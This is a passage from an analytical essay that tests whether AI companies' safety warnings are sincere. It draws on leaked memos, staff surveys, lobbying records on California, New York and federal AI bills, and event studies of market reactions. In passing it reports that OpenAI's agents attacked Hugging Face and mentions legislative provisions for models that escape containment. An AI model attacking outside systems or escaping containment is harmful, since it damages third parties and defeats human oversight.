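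Testimony and leaked documents are much harsher about how the company was run. In a deposition for the case, Sutskever confirmed writing a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but acknowledged that some of the material was second-hand. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* on that memo and on private notes Amodei wrote before Anthropic existed, which blamed Altman personally for OpenAI's problems. They also reported that OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the pledged 20%, according to people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

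Insiders also have access to models that the public has not seen. In November 2026, Axios reported fears among AI company staff about unreleased models. Those fears deserve some weight because staff can observe how the models behave, but outsiders cannot check whether they are justified until the company releases the models or lets someone else test them.

The private views that have come out about the danger of AI are about as grave as the companies' essays and graver than Anthropic's prospectus. The private views about whether the companies are behaving responsibly are much graver than anything the companies publish. If the warnings were only for show, one would expect the private views to be milder than the public ones. The evidence therefore casts more doubt on the companies' commitments than on their warnings.

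### Who gets heard

That conclusion depends on who speaks and which papers survive. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are very worried and 900 are not. If 30% of the worried employees speak publicly and only 1% of the others do, outsiders will hear from 30 worried people and nine others. They might conclude that three-quarters of the staff are very worried, when only a tenth are.

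Legal agreements can bias what outsiders hear in the other direction. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard terms for departing employees included the promise not to criticize the company that Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped it after journalists reported it. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticize the company. If such terms silenced two-thirds of the worried employees in the example, outsiders would hear from ten worried people and nine calm ones, and would have no way to tell that a contract had produced this balance.

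Evidence from lawsuits is also selective. Musk's lawyers looked for messages about broken promises, and OpenAI's lawyers looked for ones that embarrassed Musk. Neither side had much reason to publish routine messages about a properly run safety test. Supran and Oreskes faced the same objection about the internal papers they used, but they could compare those papers with all of Exxon's peer-reviewed climate research. No AI company has released a comparable set of documents.

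A survey can reach employees who would never speak to a reporter. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and the US public, and published the results in October. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If the staff answered honestly, Anthropic's executives are not making up predictions of rapid progress for investors, because most of the employees who responded expect it too.

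But the company chose the questions and decided what to publish, and a forecast of great discoveries doesn't reveal how many employees fear a catastrophe or think their employer is being careless. Staff may also doubt that a survey by their employer is anonymous. They also had money at stake. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An outside organization could ask the staff of several companies the same questions about danger, before and after they had sold their shares, and publish every answer and the response rate.

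## Does support for regulation survive an actual bill?

A company risks little by calling for regulation until a lawmaker drafts specific requirements. In May 2023, Altman proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By then, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York had drafted detailed rules, and AI companies had taken positions on them.

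### What each motive predicts

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit, a process called regulatory capture. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes fixed compliance costs, which can favour large companies. A $2 million audit would take 10% of a start-up's annual revenue of $20 million, but only 0.004% of a larger company's annual revenue of $50 billion.

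A company that wants protection from rivals should favour costly, specific duties that it can meet and they cannot. A company that wants freedom should support regulation in general but oppose specific duties or try to weaken them. A company motivated only by fear of AI should accept duties that bind it even when they give it no advantage.

Most of the American bills would do little to shut out start-ups, because they exempt small developers from the heaviest duties. California's Senate Bill 1047, for example, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who thinks a large company backed such a bill to gain an advantage has to explain how it would hurt other large companies. A company asking lawmakers to extend the duties to smaller developers would be better evidence of regulatory capture. In 2025 Anthropic instead proposed transparency rules that exempted smaller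 developers.

### What companies tell governments in writing

Public consultations let researchers compare companies with other groups that answered the same questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to a 2020 consultation that preceded the EU's AI Act, including 201 from businesses. Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. The estimated average was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for nongovernmental organizations. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as one would expect if commercial interests influenced the answers.

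Businesses wanted laxer rules than other groups did, but they still rated binding requirements as important. However, the consultation was a year before the European Commission published a draft law, so a company could give human oversight a 4 and later oppose the clause that defined it.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied 10,068 comments that the White House received in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the collection into six outlooks, after discarding 485 comments without a serious policy opinion. Sixteen of the remaining comments came from large technology companies, which generally favoured light regulation. Anthropic was the notable exception and argued for safety rules, writing that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required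 to test" for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for a federal law that overrides state ones (pre-emption).

The two language models that Carvão and colleagues compared agreed on about 85% of outlooks, but both could make the same mistakes. A bigger problem is that the companies were writing to an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to AI, so they had good reason to sound keen on deregulation.

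Another form of capture is to overwhelm regulators with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

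A company can influence a rule without citing sources in its comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Their own data do not record what each commenter wanted.

### Europe, California and New York

In June 2023, a month after Altman's licensing proposal, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk and wanted the rules to cover the applications built on them. That would have moved the duties from Google to its customers. Google seems to have been trying to avoid regulation rather than hinder competitors, because the change would also have spared start-ups that made their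 own models.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a harder test. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

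Opposition to one bill does not prove that a company's general support for regulation was insincere. Dangerous models cross state lines, so there is a good case for a national law. A fairer test is whether the company later backs a federal bill that is about as strict.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if California changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

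Its successor, SB 53, is California's current law on safety frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Supporting SB 53 required little sacrifice from Anthropic, which already published a framework. Its main rivals did too, so the law would not have given Anthropic much of an advantage either.

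New York's RAISE Act shows how a company can benefit from opposition to a bill without voicing it. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups with ties to Google, opposed the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). Trade groups speak for many members, and outsiders usually cannot tell which members asked for a position or disagreed with it. After Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

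The table lists the main positions with their dates. The lobbying figures are for the first quarter of 2026 and cover each company's federal lobbying on all subjects.

| Company | General statement | Position on specific rules | Changes sought | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023: license the most capable models | Aug. 2024: against SB 1047. Sept. 2026: for the FRONTIER Act | March 2025: pre-emption. Aug. 2025: accept the EU code in place of state rules | $1.02 million on lobbying. Its president helped fund a super PAC from 2025 |
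| Anthropic | 2026: an agency that can block dangerous models | Aug. 2024: cautiously favourable to SB 1047. Sept. 2025: for SB 53 | July 2024: no enforcement before harm. Oct. 2026: let a court decide whether to block a model | $1.56 million on lobbying. $20 million to a political group in Feb. 2026 |
| Google | 2026: an industry-funded regulator under government supervision | 2024: against SB 1047. July 2025: signed the EU code | EU AI Act: regulate applications. March 2025: pre-emption | $4.13 million on lobbying (Alphabet) |
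| Meta | 2026: no government review before release | 2024: against SB 1047. July 2025: refused to sign the EU code | March 2025: pre-emption | $7.1 million on lobbying. Tens of millions to its own super PACs from 2025 |
| xAI | Sept. 2023: Elon Musk says AI needs a referee | Aug. 2024: Musk for SB 1047. July 2025: signed only the EU code's safety chapter | July 2025: objected to the code's copyright rules | $0.19 million on lobbying (X, its social network) |

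### The federal bills of 2026

Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It proposed independent audits, incident reports and other duties that varied with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed it that September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). That month, OpenAI was also the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

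This is some evidence that OpenAI meant what it said in 2024 about preferring federal rules. But the original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, so OpenAI may have wanted the audits or may have accepted them to get the state laws overridden.

A revised version is a better test because it leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that are also better tests, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman proposed a similar requirement in 2023 and rejected it in 2025. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. In the week the two proposals appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards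 that would keep people in control of the future. Backing one of these bills would show which standards they would accept.

OpenAI says every state law should require audits, but The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The headline suggests that OpenAI was less willing than Anthropic to support the proposal. OpenAI might support audits but find three a year excessive.

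### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's clearest gap is between its published policy and a bill it helped write. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026), the policy asks for an agency with explicit power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

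Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

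Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. A district court had ruled two months earlier that the government had retaliated against the company, and an agency with the power to block models could use that power to retaliate again. The risk of retaliation does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the court should hear about only one kind of harm. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on company security and on handling models that escape containment.

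After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. If the draft had stayed private, lawmakers might have worked from it while the public knew only about the stricter policy.

The draft is also hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would not burden Anthropic's competitors.

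### What the money shows

Federal disclosures show that Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their spending on lobbying. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 at the start of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

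The lobbying forms list total spending, subjects, and often bill numbers, but companies do not have to say which side they took. If one company spent $1 million trying to strengthen the FRONTIER Act and another spent $1 million trying to defeat it, their forms could look the same. Companies also do not have to divide the total by subject. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted that Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, trade and content moderation. Their larger totals therefore do not show that they spend more on AI rules.

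Election spending is more revealing because the groups have to choose candidates. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Technology companies put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterms, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight. Leading the Future, funded in part by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours a single national framework. It named Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

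These records have limits too. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, though voters could reasonably question how much its president's views differ from the company's. Some political nonprofits can also keep their donors secret. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million because the company announced it.

### Which pattern fits each company

Meta fits the pattern of a company seeking freedom from regulation, but its positions on bills differ little from its general statements. It rejects government review before release and says that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. A lawmaker could have predicted Meta's behaviour fairly well from its public statements.

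Google also fits that pattern, with a larger gap. It accepts regulation in principle, but its 2026 plan would have developers certify their own models to the new regulator. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own procedures. Google could easily meet those requirements, but so could most rivals of its size.

OpenAI fitted the pattern from 2023 to 2025, when it asked for regulation and then opposed SB 1047 and sought pre-emption. Its support for the FRONTIER Act fits less well, because it meant accepting audits that OpenAI could have kept resisting. Political pressure may explain the change. OpenAI endorsed the Act about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when some kind of regulation had become more likely.

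xAI's record fits neither pattern. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was a young company trying to catch up, and the bill would have bound it as well as its larger rivals. That is what a person who feared AI would do, though Musk was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI. xAI later signed the safety part of the EU code but sued California over a law requiring companies to disclose information about their training data. It may object more to rules about data than to rules about catastrophe.

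Anthropic has supported more specific safety duties than the other companies, but it has also tried to limit the government's power to act before a disaster, first in California and then in its federal draft. Its record reflects both concern about AI and a desire for freedom from government intervention.

The best evidence that Anthropic seeks protection from rivals is its support for export controls. In its 2025 submission to the White House, it asked for tighter controls on exports of computing hardware and for export restrictions on certain model weights. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers without limiting Anthropic's own supply. Restrictions on weights would burden companies that give their models away, as Meta was doing, while barely affecting Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret. But someone who sincerely feared that a hostile government would misuse AI would ask for the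 same rules.

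## Do markets reward warnings and capability claims?

The charge that AI companies issue warnings to raise money makes sense only if the companies have reason to think warnings impress investors. Share prices offer one way to check. If investors take a warning as proof of a powerful product, they should bid up the company's shares. If they expect it to bring regulation or a slowdown, they should sell. If it tells them nothing new, the price should not move.

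A rise in the share price would not show why the company spoke, because an honest warning can please investors too. A consistent fall would be more informative, because an executive who kept giving warnings that cost shareholders money would probably have some motive other than the share price.

### How a price event study works

It isn't enough to see whether a share rose after an announcement, because the whole market may have risen that day. An event study on prices estimates the part of the move that the market does not explain:

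1. Choose the event date, the first trading day on which investors could act on the news. For an essay published on a Saturday, that is Monday.
2. Choose an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, such as 120 trading days ending a month earlier.
3. Use that window to fit the market model, a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope, β, measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat.
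4. Subtract the return that the model predicts for the event date from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns for the days around the event to get the cumulative abnormal return.
6. Average these totals across many events and test whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

If R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's, the two main formulas are

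abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

test statistic = average cumulative abnormal return ÷ (s/√N)

where N is the number of events and s is the standard deviation of their totals. Researchers usually call a result significant if the statistic is beyond about 2 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time.

Suppose α is 0.02% and β is 1.2. On the day of a warning, the market falls 0.5% and the company's share price falls 2%. The model predicts a fall of 0.58%, so the abnormal return is −1.42%. If the next day's abnormal return is −0.32%, the cumulative abnormal return is −1.74%.

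That 1.74% fall means little by itself. If the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.3%, two-day totals have a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so a fall of that size is not unusual. But an average fall of 1.74% across 25 warnings would be almost five times the typical chance variation in such an average.

Experts in shareholder lawsuits use the same method to estimate how much a statement moved a share price. They often add an industry index to the model, according to Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen's *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026).

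### What happens when companies release models

Most of the research is about model releases, which combine a capability claim with a product. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They looked at US government bond yields, which depend on what investors expect for the whole economy rather than on any one company's profits.

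Long-term bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so many of the windows around them overlapped. The researchers therefore used a regression that lets one day belong to several windows.

To test whether chance could explain the falls in bond yields, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. For a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, results as extreme as the real ones were rare (p = 0.039, after correcting for the number of bonds tested). A second test, which shifted the yields in time against the release dates, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.080). Neither result was significant with windows twice as long.

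Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts from the website Metaculus to separate impressive releases from disappointing ones. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17 releases. This makes coincidence less likely, though with so few events the results are fragile. Dropping any one date made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three removed the statistical significance.

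Investors' reasons are harder to determine. In the simplest economic models, people save less if they expect to be much richer or dead, and yields rise. The falls in yields would therefore mean that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, had become less likely. Yields should have risen if investors had taken the releases mainly as evidence of approaching catastrophe. But this explanation requires implausibly large changes in belief, and the researchers list others. AI may, for example, enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would also lower yields.

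The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around these releases than around random dates. Shareholders may still have reacted, because a release can help some companies and hurt others without changing their combined value.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price followed growth in paid AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. Over the five trading days around each of 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. The reaction to 36 releases by less prominent developers was weaker.

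The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which makes advertising software, and the technology industry's average exposure was close to zero, so exposure in this sense is not the same as being an AI company. The most exposed companies also outperformed in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week, so releases explain only part of their advantage.

In Taiwan, brokers and financial websites label certain companies "AI concept stocks". Chou, Chen and He (2026), in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that these shares consistently outperformed those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap was larger over longer periods. The reaction depended partly on how widely brokers and websites recognized a company as an AI stock, while the company's research spending had limited long-term effects. Investors may therefore have been responding to the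 label as much as to the technology. OpenAI's announcements raised the value of other companies, which is only indirect evidence that they raised OpenAI's own value.

### The sell-offs of February 2026

Capability claims can also lower other companies' share prices. In early February 2026, Anthropic introduced a plugin that helps Claude with legal work such as reviewing documents and sorting confidentiality agreements. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, then fell. By 5 February, there was a much wider sell-off (Ford and Reinicke, 2026, *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*). A week later, the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% in a day as investors sold shares in companies they thought AI would hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

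In the last week of February, IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic made an announcement about legacy code, as Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported. On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending collapses. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, which all appear in the story, fell by 4% or more. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

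So investors react to both capability claims and warnings, at least when they can see whose profits are at risk. But an event study of that month would have several problems.

Overlapping news makes these price moves harder to interpret. On Monday 23 February, US shares fell partly because President Trump had raised tariffs, according to AP's *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026), and investors were also reacting to fears about AI. IBM fell so much more than the market that tariffs are a poor explanation. The effects of the tariffs and Citrini's story are much harder to separate for a company that fell 4%. Earlier that month, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on the day Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round. The drop cannot have helped Anthropic raise that money, since investors must have agreed to the terms beforehand.

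Another problem is spillover, where news about one company also moves the index used as its benchmark. Suppose a new AI tool makes a legal publisher's shares fall 12% and frightens investors into selling shares in other software companies, so the software index falls 8%. If the publisher usually moves one for one with the index, the model will predict an 8% fall, and the estimated effect of the tool will be only 4%, although the tool caused the full 12%.

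Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. In July 2020, Intel's shares fell after it announced a delay to its next generation of chips, while shares of its rival AMD rose. Measured against an index containing AMD, Intel's abnormal return would look worse than it was. Johannesson and colleagues suggest several checks, such as removing affected rivals from the index, using only the whole market as a benchmark, or examining prices minute by minute. None of these works well if the news moves the whole market, as AI news sometimes does.

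Leaks are a third difficulty. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and Borri and colleagues also found that prices drifted beforehand. Companies often let outsiders try a model early, as when METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Researchers can start the event window earlier to capture leaks, but each extra day adds noise.

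Warnings have a related problem, because prices respond only to surprises. Amodei has been warning about AI for years, so investors who know his views have already allowed for them. An event study would measure the effect of one more warning, not of Anthropic's reputation for worrying. If that reputation attracts investors, the method could miss that effect entirely.

### When AI talk runs ahead of investment

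AI washing is a better test of whether talk alone can raise a share price, because it involves claims with little technology behind them. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. They excluded financial and software companies to see what happens when other kinds of business claim to use AI.

They scored each company's talk from its reports and investor presentations. A computer counted 142 AI-related terms, giving more weight to the more distinctive ones. A model that can read images then compared the charts with the text beside them and gave an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. A detailed diagram or a measured result that matched the text scored near 0, while a stock picture next to grand claims scored near 1. The two parts combine as

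talk score = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

A company with a keyword density of 0.04 and an exaggeration score of 0.9 would get 0.076, almost twice the score of a company that used the same words but backed them up.

Wen and Guo measured each company's investment by combining patent quality, spending on software and data, and the share of pay that went to research staff. They classed a company as AI washing if its talk about AI was in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was at or below the industry median. About 12% of the quarterly observations met both conditions.

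From three days before an earnings announcement to three days after it, each extra standard deviation of talk went with an abnormal return of about 1.3%. Washing companies gained no less than the others, so investors apparently could not tell them apart at first. Over 180 days they could, and each extra standard deviation of talk among washing companies went with a return about seven percentage points lower, while companies that had invested more did better. According to Wen and Guo, Li's earlier study of American companies found a similar early gain from talk, but later gains only from real investment.

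The later reversal is less certain than the early gain. Wen and Guo classified companies as washing based on their investment over the following year, then measured returns over much of the same year. A company that lost a big customer might cut its research and see its shares fall, even if its earlier claims had been honest. The investment measure also covers research staff and patents unrelated to AI, so it only roughly measures spending on AI. Wen and Guo also hypothesized that the early gain would come three to six months after disclosure, but the results they used to confirm this cover only seven days.

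Companies that had more trouble raising money tended to invest slightly less after talking more, as one would expect if talk were a cheap substitute for investment. Long-term investors, such as social security funds, tended to sell washing companies, while short-term investors bought companies that talked a lot.

Unlike most of the businesses in this study, the big AI companies plainly have the technology, and their largest backers are technology companies that can test it. If those backers are as discerning as China's long-term funds, exaggeration should help AI companies less than it helps a manufacturer trying to look modern.

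### Has anyone tested the warnings?

These studies all cover releases, earnings or ordinary companies' claims about AI. Nobody appears to have published an event study of the AI companies' own safety warnings. The closest study is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025.

Shen used software to sort the articles into recurring topics, matched the topics to seven categories of risk, and measured how much news each category received per day. Only four categories produced a usable measure. Unsafe or failing AI systems was not one of them, so the study could not test whether investors care about that risk.

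Of the four, only "misinformation" was reliably linked to returns. Shares that tended to rise when there was unexpectedly more of this news earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that tended to fall, after adjustment for other risks. The name is misleading, because the biggest peaks came from policy news, such as the EU's AI Act, presidential orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the result as investors demanding a higher return for holding companies that suffer when AI policy is uncertain. If that is right, a warning might affect prices mainly by changing what investors expect governments to do.

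Analysts and investors disagree about whether warnings about AI help or hurt the companies that build it. In September 2026, after Anthropic employees had spoken publicly about the danger of extinction, an analyst at the rating agency S&P said the end of civilization did not usually come up in meetings, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such talk could help AI companies, because if AI is that dangerous, businesses and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that the White House would respond by taking a stake in Anthropic, leaving other shareholders with less.

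A real case followed a few days later. Amodei published his essay over a weekend, calling for slower AI development, and Altman endorsed the idea. On Monday 14 September, the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and its technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 1%, but the index closed down 0.56%, so some of the reaction may have faded within hours.

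If the technology sector usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, the model would predict a fall of about 0.6%, leaving an abnormal return of roughly −1.1%. A negative abnormal return is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. However, investors had other reasons to sell technology shares that day. Oil prices were rising after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached 5.38%, and traders thought the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates that Wednesday. Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would not go public until 2027. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, which would be surprising if investors expected every AI developer to suffer.

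The essay also combined a warning with a call to slow down. Chipmakers would lose sales in a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, so their investors could have sold without considering the danger. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need warnings that proposed no slowdown. None of these prices was Anthropic's, so the essay could have hurt Anthropic's suppliers while persuading investors that Anthropic itself was worth more.

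### Why the AI companies are hard to study

OpenAI has never had a daily share price, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. The valuations from their funding rounds are months apart, with dozens of announcements in between. Researchers can use substitutes, but each has serious drawbacks.

Employees and early investors sometimes sell their shares privately (secondary sales). These sales happen irregularly, the prices are often confidential, and the parties may have agreed on a price weeks before the sale. Prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as a company's future valuation, have prices every day. But if few people are betting, one person with a strong opinion can move the price.

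The remaining option is to study a listed company that owns part of an AI company. Suppose a backer worth $2.4 trillion holds 15% of a lab worth $965 billion (Anthropic's valuation in May). The stake is worth about $145 billion, or 6% of the backer's value. If a warning cuts the lab's value by 5%, the backer loses about $7.2 billion, which should lower its share price by only 0.3%.

The backer's abnormal return might easily have a standard deviation of 1.3% a day, more than four times the effect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs approximately

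N = (2.8 × noise ÷ effect)² = (2.8 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 150 events

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detecting an effect. No AI company has issued 150 separate, surprising warnings. Using a five-day window instead of a one-day window, to allow for leaks, would require five times as many. But nine would be enough if each warning changed the lab's value by 20%.

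Even 150 events might not be enough if the backer also owns part of a rival, as Amazon does. A warning from Anthropic that sent customers to OpenAI could lower the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic and raise the value of its stake in OpenAI, so Amazon's share price might hardly change.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it listed, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). That rise does not show that the warnings in the prospectus helped, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. But now that the shares trade daily, researchers can measure how the price reacts to later warnings. If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 4%, they could detect a 5% reaction with about half a dozen warnings, but would need about 125 to detect a 1% reaction.

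The first candidate is Amodei's essay of 30 November, in which he announced the pretraining delay. Only five trading days passed between Anthropic's debut and the essay, far too few to estimate how the company's shares normally move. A researcher could use the months after the essay instead, provided the essay did not change how the shares normally move.

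## Do statements follow funding rounds, laws and rival releases?

Researchers can also run an event study with a company's statements as the outcome rather than the event, testing whether the company issues more warnings, promises or boasts around funding rounds, new laws and rivals' releases than at other times. Critics who say that safety talk follows financial incentives are predicting this kind of pattern. No published study seems to have tested for it at AI companies.

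Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They counted key terms in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Risk" appeared 45, 203 and 386 times in those years.

Wilfley and colleagues connect the change in OpenAI's language to its growing commercialization, but they did not compare the timing of the change with the dates of investments, laws or releases. Their yearly totals are too coarse for that comparison, since in 2023 alone OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman testified to the Senate, and the company signed the White House commitments. The totals are also not adjusted for the number of articles, so part of the change may come from OpenAI publishing more overall.

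Two features of the data could mislead anyone who tries a finer comparison. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a reinforcement learning term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so a simple word count would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was preoccupied with government. OpenAI also changed the label on a 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", so researchers need archived copies of what the company originally published.

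### Press releases before share sales and mergers

Finance researchers have run this kind of test on ordinary companies. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, found that listed companies disclosed much more, starting six months before they sold new shares. The increase was greatest in the kinds of disclosure that companies control most, and tended to be larger when existing shareholders were also selling. Forward-looking statements, which securities law discourages before a sale, did not become more frequent. A study of AI companies should therefore count forward-looking statements separately.

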